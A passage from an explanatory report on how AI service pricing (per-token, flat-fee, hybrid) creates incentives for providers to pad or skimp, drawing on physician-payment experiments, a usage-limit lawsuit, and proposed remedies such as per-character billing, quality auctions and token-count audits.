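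Customers who start paying by the token also have a reason to write more concise requests and choose cheaper models, so total use could fall even if GitHub's software became more wasteful. Before the switch, GitHub let individual subscribers download a report that compared their existing charges with an estimate under the new tariff, according to GitHub's *prepare for your move to usage based billing*. These reports would make a useful baseline, but they can't show whether the new tariff changed usage because they apply both tariffs to the same past usage.

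Researchers could avoid most of these problems by sending identical coding tasks from an annual account and a monthly one, using the same model and settings. If the software took more steps for the monthly account, customer behavior couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could also check whether answers get longer once a subscriber has used up the allowance, which is when padding would start to earn the provider more money. Either test would require repeating each task many times.

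## What goes wrong when the price is fixed?

A fixed price gives the seller no reason to pad token counts, but it encourages customers to use the service for things they wouldn't pay for separately. Light users also cover the cost of heavy ones, and the seller has a reason to skimp. Most of the evidence on skimping comes from medicine, where a doctor may earn either a fee for each service or a fixed sum.

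### Doctors in the laboratory

Under *fee-for-service*, a doctor earns a fee for each consultation, test or treatment, much as an AI provider charges for each token. Under *capitation*, the doctor receives a fixed sum per patient and bears the cost of the patient's treatment.

Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, compared the two payment systems in a laboratory experiment with 42 medical students in Bonn. Each student played a doctor and chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients, knowing how every choice would affect the patient's benefit and the student's own profit. The researchers donated the monetary value of the patients' benefits to a charity that pays for eye operations, so choices that gave the imaginary patients less benefit also reduced the money available to treat real ones.

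A student who cared only about profit would have provided no services at all under capitation, and the maximum of 10 to most patients under fee-for-service. The students' actual choices were much closer to what the patients needed:

| Patient's health | Services needed | Fee-for-service: average provided | Capitation: average provided | Fee-for-service: benefit lost | Capitation: benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
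| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |
| All patients | 5 | 6.60 | 4.40 | 10% | 13% |

Capitation, a fixed payment per patient, cut the number of services by a third. It helped healthy patients, who had been getting twice what they needed, but the sickest patients got about one and a half services too few. The difference in lost benefit was statistically significant only for the healthy patients, so the greater harm to the others is less certain. If AI services work the same way, a fixed price will mostly reduce waste on easy tasks and lower quality on hard ones.

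Students took the most profitable option in only 8% of their choices, and a company might take it more often. But a company's dissatisfied customers can leave, an option the imaginary patients didn't have with their doctors.

### Between a fee and a fixed sum

The closest match to a two-part tariff is an experiment in *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians* (Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2015). It used a similar set-up with 213 students, most of whom weren't studying medicine. In the main groups, each student worked first under fee-for-service or capitation and then under a mixture of the two, which paid a smaller fee per service plus a fixed sum per patient. Patients again needed an average of five services, and perfect treatment would have given them an average benefit of 10.33.

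| Payment per patient | Most profitable number of services | Average provided | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per service | 10 | 7.11 | 7.51 |
| 3.6 plus 1.6 per service | 8 | 6.92 | 7.68 |
| 6.4 plus 1.2 per service | 6 | 5.50 | 9.44 |
| 8.4 plus 0.8 per service | 4 | 4.67 | 9.68 |
| 9.6 plus 0.4 per service | 2 | 3.66 | 8.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 8.02 |

The two middle tariffs gave patients 91% and 94% of the possible benefit, compared with 73% under fee-for-service and 78% under capitation. This fits the rule that the unit price should equal marginal cost. In the experiment, each service cost the student more than the one before, and at around five services, an additional service cost about 1. One of the middle tariffs paid slightly more than that per service, and the other paid slightly less.

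Even with a fee of exactly 1, a selfish student would have given all patients five services, including those who needed three or seven. The good results also depended on students caring about the patients, and students differed a lot in how much they cared.

Some control groups had the same fee per service as one of the mixed tariffs but a smaller fixed sum, 2 instead of 3.6 or 8 instead of 9.6. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of the corresponding main group. This experimental result directly supports the claim that a fixed fee doesn't change the incentive unless the unit price changes too. The support is limited, though, because the differences in the fixed sum were small and the control groups had only 87 students in total.

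A fixed price per case resembles charging per AI task more than capitation does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of fee-for-service, diagnosis-related-group, and mixed payment systems*, tested this kind of payment on 210 medical students in Beijing. In *Physician altruism under the change from pure payment system*, by the same group, students missed the best quantity of services by an average of 1.30 under a fixed price per case and 0.96 under fee-for-service. Mixed payment cut these errors to 0.62 and 0.69, respectively. The share of exactly right decisions rose from 26% to 53% for students who started with the fixed price, and from 40% to 50% for those who started with fee-for-service.

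### Doctors in practice

Real payment reforms have had less consistent effects. Quebec's reform, the one most like shifting AI revenue from per-token charges to a fixed fee, replaced fee-for-service with a base wage and a reduced fee for each service. Doctors then provided fewer services but spent more time on each, according to a study that Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues summarize. When Denmark instead added fees to a fixed payment, its general practitioners provided more tests and treatments and referred fewer patients elsewhere. But a comparison in Ontario found no difference in hospital use between fee-for-service and capitation.

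A later review, *Effects of mixed provider payment systems and aligned cost sharing practices*, found four articles on blended payment, which reported that it slowed the growth of health spending moderately or not at all. *General practice incentives*, a review of research from several countries, also describes the evidence on blended payment as mixed. Improvements were mostly in the processes that payers had rewarded rather than in patient outcomes.

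Field studies can't isolate a tariff's effect as well as experiments can, because reforms often change several parts of the payment system at once. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence of the direction of the incentive, but they are a poor guide to how much a given tariff would change an AI provider's behaviour.

### How an AI provider can skimp

A provider can skimp by shortening the model's reasoning, using a cheaper model or tightening usage limits. The tariff doesn't affect all three in the same way.

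A fixed price rewards the provider for shortening the reasoning, and customers who can't read it may not notice. Shortening it to save money can also be hard to distinguish from a reasonable attempt to save time, the reason Anthropic gave for lowering Claude Code's default effort.

A provider can save far more by using a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses figures from a benchmark of software faults on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%. Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run, so a provider that charged a fixed price for Opus but secretly used Sonnet would cut its running costs by about 70%. A customer couldn't detect the switch from one failed task, because Opus also fails on 39% of the tasks.

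Velasevic and colleagues prove that a payment that depends only on time always favours the cheaper model. The provider collects the same amount with either model, so it keeps whatever it saves. Per-token billing doesn't prevent substitution either. If both models write the same number of tokens, the provider saves the difference in cost whatever the price per token. Lin and colleagues tested a gateway that charged by the token, and most of its "GPT-5" answers failed their identification test. Moving revenue into a fee therefore adds a reason to shorten reasoning, but providers already have a reason to substitute a cheaper model.

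Tighter limits are a problem specific to subscriptions. The earlier plan costs $100 a month and includes 10 million tokens. If the provider cuts the allowance to 8 million, a subscriber who needs 10 million can either stop at the new limit, which saves the provider $8 of computing, or buy the missing 2 million tokens at $10 per million, which earns the provider an extra $20. The advertised price stays at $100 in both cases.

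### The dispute over "20x"

In June 2026, two subscribers sued Anthropic over how it advertised its Claude Max plans. It offered "5x more usage than Pro" for $100 a month and "20x more usage than Pro" for $200. These multiples applied to each five-hour session, but subscribers also had a weekly limit, which was not five or 20 times Pro's. The court order in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, published on Justia, cites the plaintiffs' calculation that the two plans gave 3.5 and 6 times Pro's weekly usage for one model, Sonnet 4.

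If those figures are right, the larger plans were poor value for anyone who regularly reached the weekly limit. Compared with the $20 Pro plan, the $100 plan cost five times as much for 3.5 times the usage, or 43% more per unit of usage. The $200 plan cost ten times as much for six times the usage, or 67% more per unit. One plaintiff, Karl Kahn, said a single session on the $200 plan could use 15% of the week's allowance. At that rate, the allowance would cover fewer than seven full sessions a week.

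In September, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company accused the subscribers of ignoring what its promises said. Anthropic argued that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session, as a help page explained. It also pointed out that its website disclosed both session and weekly limits.

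On 6 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let much of the case continue. He found that monthly subscribers could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much usage per month, and that the explanation about sessions was two links away from the main sales pages. The claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract can proceed, as can one plaintiff's claim under a state consumer law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, reports that Tse dismissed claims under two other California laws. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Tse has not ruled that Anthropic misled anyone.

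He also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. Of the claims in the case, this is the closest to skimping, because subscribers would have received less after they had paid. The plaintiffs may amend the claims he dismissed, but for now the ruling protects subscribers more against misleading multiples than against cuts to their limits.

A week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) cites Anthropic help pages that list Ultra's weekly usage as ten times Pro's. Ultra also costs ten times as much, so the price per unit of usage is the same. The plaintiffs' figure of six times was for an older model, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

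### Heavy users and light users

Usage limits also curb overuse by customers. Once customers have paid a flat fee, another request costs them nothing, so they have reason to send any request that is worth the wait. Suppose a 10,000-token job costs the provider 4 cents and is worth 1 cent to the customer. The customer wouldn't send it if tokens were priced at cost, but would under a flat fee, causing a net loss of 3 cents even though the provider hasn't padded anything.

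The RAND health insurance experiment, which compared insurance plans, provides some evidence on this kind of overuse. Patients who had to pay part of the cost used less of every type of care. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues report that this had almost no effect on the average person's health but harmed poor people who were already ill. Charging for use seems to deter mostly low-value care, but it can also deter people from getting care they need. A price per token might similarly discourage customers with little money from making useful requests.

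When the price is fixed, light users pay part of the cost of heavy use. Suppose a provider has ten subscribers. Nine use 2 million tokens a month, costing the provider $8 each, and one uses 32 million, costing $128. The total is $200, so the provider breaks even by charging each subscriber $20. The light users then pay two and a half times what they cost, and the heavy user pays less than a sixth. If three light users leave, the provider has to charge the remaining seven subscribers just over $25 each to break even, which may lead more of them to leave.

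A usage limit can stop this. If the provider caps everyone at 10 million tokens, the heavy user costs $40 instead of $128, and the break-even price falls to $11.20. Heavy users may therefore see a tighter limit as skimping, while everyone else gets a price cut if the seller lowers the price. The provider also has a reason to make heavy users leave. Economists have the same worry about capitation, which may lead doctors to favour healthy patients.

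Some companies have responded by charging for usage again, as GitHub did after the cost of long sessions rose. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, describes a similar change at Lovable, which lets people create software with AI. Lovable started with subscriptions but now charges for tokens once customers use up their plan's allowance. Singh explains that usage-based or hybrid prices reflect costs better because two users can create very different workloads.

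Singh is an executive at Stripe, a payments company whose customers include Lovable, so Singh isn't a neutral source. But Singh makes the same argument about costs as GitHub. Singh also cites Stripe research that linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people opening multiple accounts. People who abuse free trials pay neither a fee nor a price per token, so the whole cost of their tokens falls on the company and its paying customers.

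Charging heavy users for more of what they use also brings back the reward for padding once they have used up their allowance.

### Paying for measured quality

A buyer could discourage skimping without paying by the token by tying payment to the quality of the work. *Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* reports a later medical experiment whose participants included practising doctors. Bonuses for measured quality reduced the average error from 1.77 services to 0.65 under capitation, where the problem was skimping, and from 1.82 to 0.63 under fee-for-service, where it was overtreatment. However, the researchers knew exactly how much treatment each patient needed.

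Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen applied this idea to AI-written text in 2024, using contracts of a fixed length. Velasevic and colleagues extend it to services that a customer can leave at any time, and show that two simple contracts can fail in that setting.

- **Pay for each success.** Suppose the customer leaves after the first success. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the one with the lower cost per success. If an attempt costs $1 with Sonnet and $3.36 with Opus, the first success costs an average of $2.00 with Sonnet and about $5.50 with Opus.
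- **Pay only if every task succeeds.** If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to use the better model.

Their solution is a fixed bonus that the provider earns if its results are at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. With s successes and f failures, the test for Opus against Sonnet is

(0.50 ÷ 0.61)^s × (0.50 ÷ 0.39)^f ≤ 1.

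Each success lowers the number on the left and each failure raises it. After 100 tasks, the provider gets the bonus if at least 56 succeeded. A provider that always used Opus would miss the bonus about 13% of the time, and one that always used Sonnet would get it about 14% of the time.

These probabilities determine how large the bonus has to be. Using Sonnet for all 100 tasks would save the provider $236 but lower its chance of getting the bonus by about 73 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least about $320. That amount is enough if both sides know the contract will last exactly 100 tasks. If the customer can leave at any time, the bonus has to be large enough to work under every rule the customer might use to decide when to leave. A more lenient test would deny honest providers the bonus less often but would require a larger bonus.

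The buyer needs a reliable score for each piece of work, and estimates of both models' success rates and costs, to set up this contract. Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version that needs less information. The provider promises an average quality, and a running total rises when the work scores below that level and falls when it scores above. This test uses only the scores, and it limits the risk of leaving a provider unpaid when it has kept its promise. To set a large enough bonus, the buyer still needs some idea of what the provider could save by cheating.

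A contract designed around one cheaper model may not deter the use of another. In the researchers' test with the Claude models on the benchmark, one contract deterred the use of every alternative, but their theory doesn't guarantee this. The researchers also assume the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a small business buying from a large developer usually lacks.

Scoring the work is probably the greatest difficulty. A buyer can run tests on software but may have no quick way to tell whether a legal analysis or a medical summary is right. If the buyer does the scoring, they have a reason to report failures to avoid paying. A provider that knows the test may improve only what the test measures, much as general practices mostly improved the processes that earned them money.

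## Which other billing rules and checks discourage padding?

A buyer who can't score a provider's work can still change what the bill is based on, or look for a way to check the token count. The table compares the main options with ordinary per-token billing at a price above cost.

| Rule or check | Over-reporting | Over-generation | Does it invite skimping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per character | Stops it for visible text | No effect | Not if it also covers reasoning |
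| Price per compressed kilobyte of output, reasoning free | Stops it | Stops it for reasoning, not for the visible answer | Yes |
| Auction on price and quality | Stops it | Stops it | Not if someone can measure quality |
| Price per successful outcome | Stops it for tokens, not for outcomes | Stops it | Somewhat, and more if the test of success is weak |
| Spending cap | Limits it | Limits it | No, but it can cut off useful work |
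| Audit of the reported tokens | Catches some | Catches little | No |
| Attested or certified meter | Stops it | Little effect | No |
| Buyers comparing cost per completed task | Discourages it | Discourages it | Yes, if buyers can't judge the result |

### Charging by the character

Charging per character removes the gain from splitting visible text into more tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* also proves that no other pricing rule that adds up a price for each token removes this gain.

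In the proof, if two ways of splitting a text into tokens had different prices, the provider could report the more expensive split whenever the model produced the cheaper one, and keep the difference at no extra cost. To remove this gain, the price must be the same for every split of the text.

One possible split puts each character in a token of its own. For "Damascus", this gives eight tokens, whose total price is the sum of the prices of the eight letters. Every other split must cost the same, so "Dam" plus "ascus" must also cost the sum of its letters. The same argument works for any text, whose price must therefore be

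(number of a's × price of an a) + (number of b's × price of a b) + …

and so on through the alphabet, digits and punctuation. Conversely, a price of this form depends only on the text, so a provider gains nothing by re-splitting it. The provider could charge more for some characters than for others, but one price for all of them is simpler. The proof assumes that every character is also a token in the vocabulary, which is true of most tokenizers.

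Charging by the character would also remove the price differences that Chatzi and colleagues found between identical answers. A new tokenizer that produced 30% more tokens would no longer raise the bill for visible text.

The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its margin would vary from one answer to the next. To keep the average margin about the same, the paper suggests multiplying the old token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. If a million tokens cost $4 to produce, the provider's profit depends on how long the tokens are:

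| Characters per token | Revenue per million tokens | Profit per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.50 | $8.50 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $6.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 1.5 | $3.75 | −$0.25 |

In a test with the smallest Llama model, a provider that had earned a 20% margin under per-token billing would still have made a profit on 92.4% of answers. Margins fell for languages such as Russian and Chinese, which need more tokens per character. Speakers of those languages would pay less, but providers would have less reason to serve them. Aun and colleagues see a similar danger in any billing method that charges the same for the same content in every language.

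Under per-character billing, longer answers would still earn the provider more money. A thousand needless tokens of visible English come to about 4,000 characters, which would earn the provider one cent and cost it 0.4 cents, the same as under per-token billing. Buyers also can't count hidden characters any better than hidden tokens. Charging by the character therefore solves a fairly small part of the problem, and a buyer with a public tokenizer could already partly check that part.

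### Leaving the reasoning off the bill

In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) proposes charging only for the text the buyer receives, with input and reasoning free. A public program, zstd, would compress each answer, and the buyer would pay for each kilobyte of the result. Both sides could run the same version of zstd and get the same size. Compression replaces repeated passages with short references to the first copy, so a provider would earn little by repeating text.

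With no hidden quantity on the bill, the provider has nothing to over-report. It also has no reason to generate needless reasoning, which raises its costs without raising its revenue. Sarantinos adds that a developer would keep everything it saved by making its model reason more efficiently.

But the price of the answer would then have to cover the cost of the reasoning, which would make padding the answer more profitable. Suppose a model uses 18,000 reasoning tokens to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, at a total cost of 7.6 cents, and the answer compresses to two kilobytes. The provider has to charge 3.8 cents per kilobyte to break even. Another kilobyte, or about 500 tokens, costs 0.2 cents to generate, so adding it increases the provider's profit by 3.6 cents. Under per-token billing at $10 per million, the same padding would increase profit by 0.3 cents.

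Compression is a weak defence against padding with extra caveats and examples, because when these are freshly worded they compress about as well as useful text. Sarantinos expects buyers to notice irrelevant filler, but they may find it harder to object to on-topic filler.

The provider also has a strong incentive to skimp on reasoning. If the provider in this example cut the reasoning to 1,800 tokens, its cost would fall from 7.6 cents to about 1.1 cents and the bill would stay the same. A hard question with a one-word answer would bring in almost nothing, however long the model worked on it. Sarantinos compares the seller to an insurer, which sets a price for the whole pool of customers rather than for each claim. Such pricing could cover the seller's average costs, but it wouldn't give it a reason to spend more on a hard request.

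Sarantinos therefore pairs the meter with a separate institution that grades sellers. It would mix test questions with known answers into ordinary traffic, perhaps one request in 2,000, and send more business to sellers that did well. Buyers would fund it through a small markup, and sellers could never pay for their own grades. The test questions might work well for mathematics and programming. A legal memo has no single right answer, so Sarantinos would use a specially trained AI judge. Its verdicts would support a statistical grade for the seller but would not guarantee the quality of any one memo.

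### An auction on price and quality

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction as a remedy for the needless computing in their compute-choice game. It is a *reverse* auction because sellers compete for a buyer's work, and a *second-price* auction because the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's offer. It works as follows:

1. The user gives a platform a small set of requests that are typical of the task.
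2. Each provider decides how much computing to use, estimates the quality of its answers and bids that quality together with a price. Quality is in dollars, according to what it is worth to the user.
3. The platform subtracts each provider's price from its quality and gives the task to the provider with the largest difference.
4. The user pays the winner's quality minus the value (quality minus price) of the runner-up's offer.

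In the game's two-provider example, provider 1's low mode gives answers worth $1.40 to the user and costs $0.25 to run, while its high mode gives answers worth $1.80 and costs $1.00. Provider 2's best offer, priced at cost, gives the user a net value of $0.50. If provider 1 wins with the low mode, it collects $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and makes a profit of $0.65. With the high mode, it collects $1.30 and makes a profit of $0.30. It therefore chooses the low mode, whereas it chose the high mode under a fixed 25% markup.

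The auction has this effect because the payment rises by exactly what the extra quality is worth to the user, so more computing is profitable only if it adds more value than it costs. Skimping lowers the payment in the same way, and token counts don't affect it. A provider also gains nothing by bidding a price above its cost, since its own price affects whether it wins but not how much it collects.

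The auction raises the total surplus, but users don't always share in the gain. They do best when the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner. In the example, the user gets $0.50 of value, slightly less than the $0.55 from the high mode at the fixed markup, and provider 1 takes the whole gain. In the simulated market with nine providers, the user's value rose by 29% and the provider's profit fell by 28%. With three providers of reasoning models, the user's value rose by only 2.8%, while profit tripled.

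A provider could exaggerate its quality to win the task, so Artola Velasco and colleagues extend the auction by having the platform score a sample of the winner's answers and base the payment on measured quality. Suppose provider 2 wins by promising quality worth $2.00 at a price of $0.50, but its answers turn out to be worth $1.00. Provider 1's offer was worth $1.15, so provider 2's payment is $1.00 − $1.15 = −$0.15, which means it owes the user 15 cents on top of the 50 cents it spent on computing.

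This requires a fair estimate of quality, which is feasible for code with good tests but not for advice the user can't judge even afterwards. The model also assumes everyone values quality equally. Providers could also collude. If provider 2 agreed to make an offer worth nothing, provider 1's payment in the low mode would rise from $0.90 to $1.40. Users would have to trust the platform too, since it sees all the bids and could misstate the second-best one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* cites a price-fixing scandal over Google's second-price auctions as an example of a company risking its reputation for profit.

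### Paying for results and capping the bill

A simpler rule is to charge per outcome. If a buyer pays $2 for each software fault that the provider fixes, the token count doesn't affect the bill, and the provider bears the cost of waste. The provider will keep trying as long as the chance of success times $2 is more than the next attempt costs, so an attempt that costs 10 cents needs more than a 5% chance of success. If a fix is worth $10 to the buyer, attempts with a 1% to 5% chance would also be worth making, but the provider won't make them. It still skimps less than it would under a fixed price per request, which it collects even if it fails.

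Billing by outcome still requires someone to count the outcomes. Sarantinos objects to per-request pricing because a seller would do best by stopping early and splitting a long job into several billable steps. A seller paid by outcome could similarly count one repair as three, or mark a support ticket as solved when the customer has given up. Buyers can at least see these outcomes, unlike reasoning tokens.

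A spending cap, like a limit on reasoning tokens, doesn't make padding less profitable until the bill reaches the cap. A tighter cap leaves less room for padding but is more likely to stop the model before it finishes. A single cap can cover an agent's many requests. In TokenProv, the billing system that Du and colleagues propose, the user signs limits on tokens, attempts, retries and spending for the whole job before it starts. An auditor can later check the agent's calls against those limits.

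### Auditing the token count

Buyers who still pay by the token need a way to check the count. *CoIn*, by Sun and colleagues, describes an audit for hidden reasoning. The provider uses a model chosen by the auditor to convert the reasoning into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then combines them into one short code using a hash tree, in which changing any entry changes the code. The auditor receives the code, asks for a few randomly chosen entries and checks that they fit it. This verifies that the provider has a record for every token it billed. A second check scores how relevant the sampled reasoning is to the answer, to catch filler.

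In tests, the CoIn audit detected up to 94.7% of padded responses, but it detected 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were forged. A provider that padded modestly would therefore usually pass a single audit, though five audits with independent results would catch it about 92% of the time. CoIn requires the provider's cooperation, and it generally won't catch reasoning that is relevant but unnecessary.

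*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that needs less help from the provider. The tool, PALACE, is a language model trained to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer. The provider has to release sample questions with full reasoning for training, but plays no part in individual audits. In one test, 63.81% of the predictions came within 33% of the true count.

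Such a wide tolerance makes PALACE a poor check on a single bill, since 10% padding falls well inside it. Totals over many requests are more informative if the errors tend to cancel out. Habitual overthinking is harder to catch because it also appears in the provider's samples, so PALACE learns to include it in its estimates.

For visible text, the problem is whether the provider has reported the tokens the model actually used. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model uses on average to write that exact text. Let E be the reported count minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

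new score = old score × (1 + λ × E),

where λ determines how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to grow. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening to an honest provider.

Suppose a provider adds an average of five tokens per answer and λ is 0.01. Ignoring random variation, the score grows by 5% with each answer and passes 20 after 62 answers. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, Velasco and colleagues detected misreporting within about 70 answers.

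An auditor can get the necessary probabilities from an open model, but for a proprietary one it needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient. But their test covers only how the provider split the text into tokens, so a long-winded answer with an accurate token count passes.

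Buyers can also test a service without the provider's help, as *The More It Says, the More You Pay* did with 15 services, but testing answer length can't verify a hidden token count. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that audits that rely on the provider's own evidence are unreliable. They recommend attested hardware, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by a third party instead.

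Even an accurate token count may not show whether the work was necessary. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines services that generate several lines of reasoning for one question and charge for all of them. It concludes that a provider can charge for unneeded reasoning in a way that even the most powerful audit can't reliably detect. Changing the incentive is therefore a more promising remedy for this kind of over-generation than auditing.

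### Meters outside the provider's control

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program inside, which is called *attestation*. An auditor who has approved that program can then rely on its token counts without trusting the provider.

TokenProv can use attested hardware to tie each bill to the input, model and tokens of a particular run. Alternatively, the provider can commit to a record of the run when it issues the receipt, and produce a cryptographic proof only if audited. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay during use from 1.20 seconds to less than nine milliseconds.

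Du and colleagues also cover agents and resellers. Their auditor matches each receipt to one call that the provider accepted, so it can detect a reseller that bills for one call twice and leaves out another. The user's signed instructions can specify which models the reseller may use and how it may change a prompt, so the audit could also expose a cheaper substitute model or an unauthorized addition to the prompt that tells the model to reason at length.

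The auditor rejected all 1,600 false claims in one set of tests. With TokenProv, the service handled 94% to 107% as much work as without it. But this speed test used receipts that the provider only signed, without the hardware or proofs that would make its counts trustworthy, so it doesn't show the full slowdown from secure billing. The receipts would also be valid for a model that habitually generates more reasoning than it needs.

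In re-execution, a third party runs the same request again and compares the token counts. This is easiest with an open model. For a proprietary model, a buyer could compare the developer's service with a cloud company's version of the same model, where the cloud company counts the tokens. Since counts vary between runs, a single comparison proves little. If the standard deviation is half the average count, the buyer would need about 400 runs on each service for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Both services would also need the same settings, and the comparison wouldn't reveal any overthinking built into the model, because it would raise both counts.

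Official certification could spare buyers from checking the meter themselves. Sarantinos points to the history of electricity, which companies first sold at a monthly price per lamp. Meters that recorded energy use appeared around 1889, and metered billing replaced the per-lamp price within a decade. These meters recorded how much electricity customers used, but not whether anybody needed the light. Taxi meters have a similar limit, and New York's regular checks of them didn't prevent drivers from taking detours. In Athens, most of the overcharging came from false surcharges, which a certified meter wouldn't have stopped. A certified token counter likewise wouldn't show whether the tokens were needed or prevent false surcharges.

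It would also need frequent approval, because AI providers update their software far more often than taxi companies change their meters. Attestation could serve as a seal, because the hardware would no longer report the approved version if the provider changed the program.

Aun and colleagues suggest borrowing other practices from utilities. One meter would count tokens where requests enter the service, and another would record what happens in the software that runs the model. Their token counts would have to match exactly, and no one could change a log entry later. This would catch many accidental errors, but an operator that controlled both meters could falsify both, so an outside body would still have to inspect them. Operators would also declare how accurately their meter reflects the cost of a request.

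They prove that this accuracy can't be perfect if the meter measures each request separately and ignores other traffic. Suppose generating a token takes 32 units of work to read the model's weights, plus one unit for the request's own context. A request running alone takes 33 units per token. If 32 requests run together, they share one reading of the weights, so generating a token for each takes 64 units in total, or two per request. A meter that reports the same amount of work per token in both cases must be wrong in at least one of them.

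Aun and colleagues would therefore adjust charges afterwards for the number of requests that shared the machine. In their tests, this kept the error in the energy figures on customers' statements to 9%, compared with up to 70.5% when they assumed that number was constant. But buyers would have to trust the operator's record of how busy its machines were.

### Can buyers discipline providers themselves?

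A buyer doesn't have to know which tokens were necessary if it knows what a completed job costs. Suppose two services each receive 1,000 jobs and complete 800 of them. One charges $10 per million tokens and pads its count by 20%, so it bills for 12 million tokens. That comes to $120, or 15 cents per completed job. The other charges $11 per million and bills for 10 million tokens without padding, which comes to $110, or 13.75 cents per completed job. Buyers who make this comparison will choose the second service, although its price per token is higher. A provider that pads will therefore lose customers as it would if it raised its price.

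Competition may also encourage providers to prove that their token counts are accurate. Sarantinos argues that once one seller offers a measurement that buyers can verify, buyers will suspect rivals that don't.

Large buyers can also run an open model themselves, so nobody over-reports tokens to them, and they keep the savings if they install a tool that cuts needless reasoning. At the $2.40 an hour that Feng and Stiller assumed for a GPU, running one all month costs about $1,750. A customer who pays $100 a month for 10 million tokens wouldn't save anything. One who buys more than 175 million tokens a month at the same price might, provided that a single GPU can handle the work and the open model is good enough. Smaller buyers can choose between companies that host the same open model.

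Sellers are likely to pad less on routine work that buyers can test. A software company can test the code it receives, and a support department can see whether customers come back with the same problem. Buyers with hundreds of similar jobs a month can also notice a rise in cost that normal variation would hide in a dozen jobs.

Competition works less well if one provider is far ahead, as in the compute-choice game. Switching can also be expensive for a company that has adapted its instructions and software to one model, or has paid for a year in advance. If all the available models produce similar amounts of unnecessary reasoning, comparing them won't reveal it. Employees who don't pay the bill are unlikely to compare models at all.

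Cost per completed task is also misleading when buyers can't tell whether the task is complete. A service that skimps on a legal analysis but writes it persuasively will look cheap, while one that does the necessary work may seem to be padding its bill. A person who asks an occasional legal or medical question has too few bills to compare and no reliable way to score the answers. Competition protects these buyers least, and an auction or an outcome price would also help them least.
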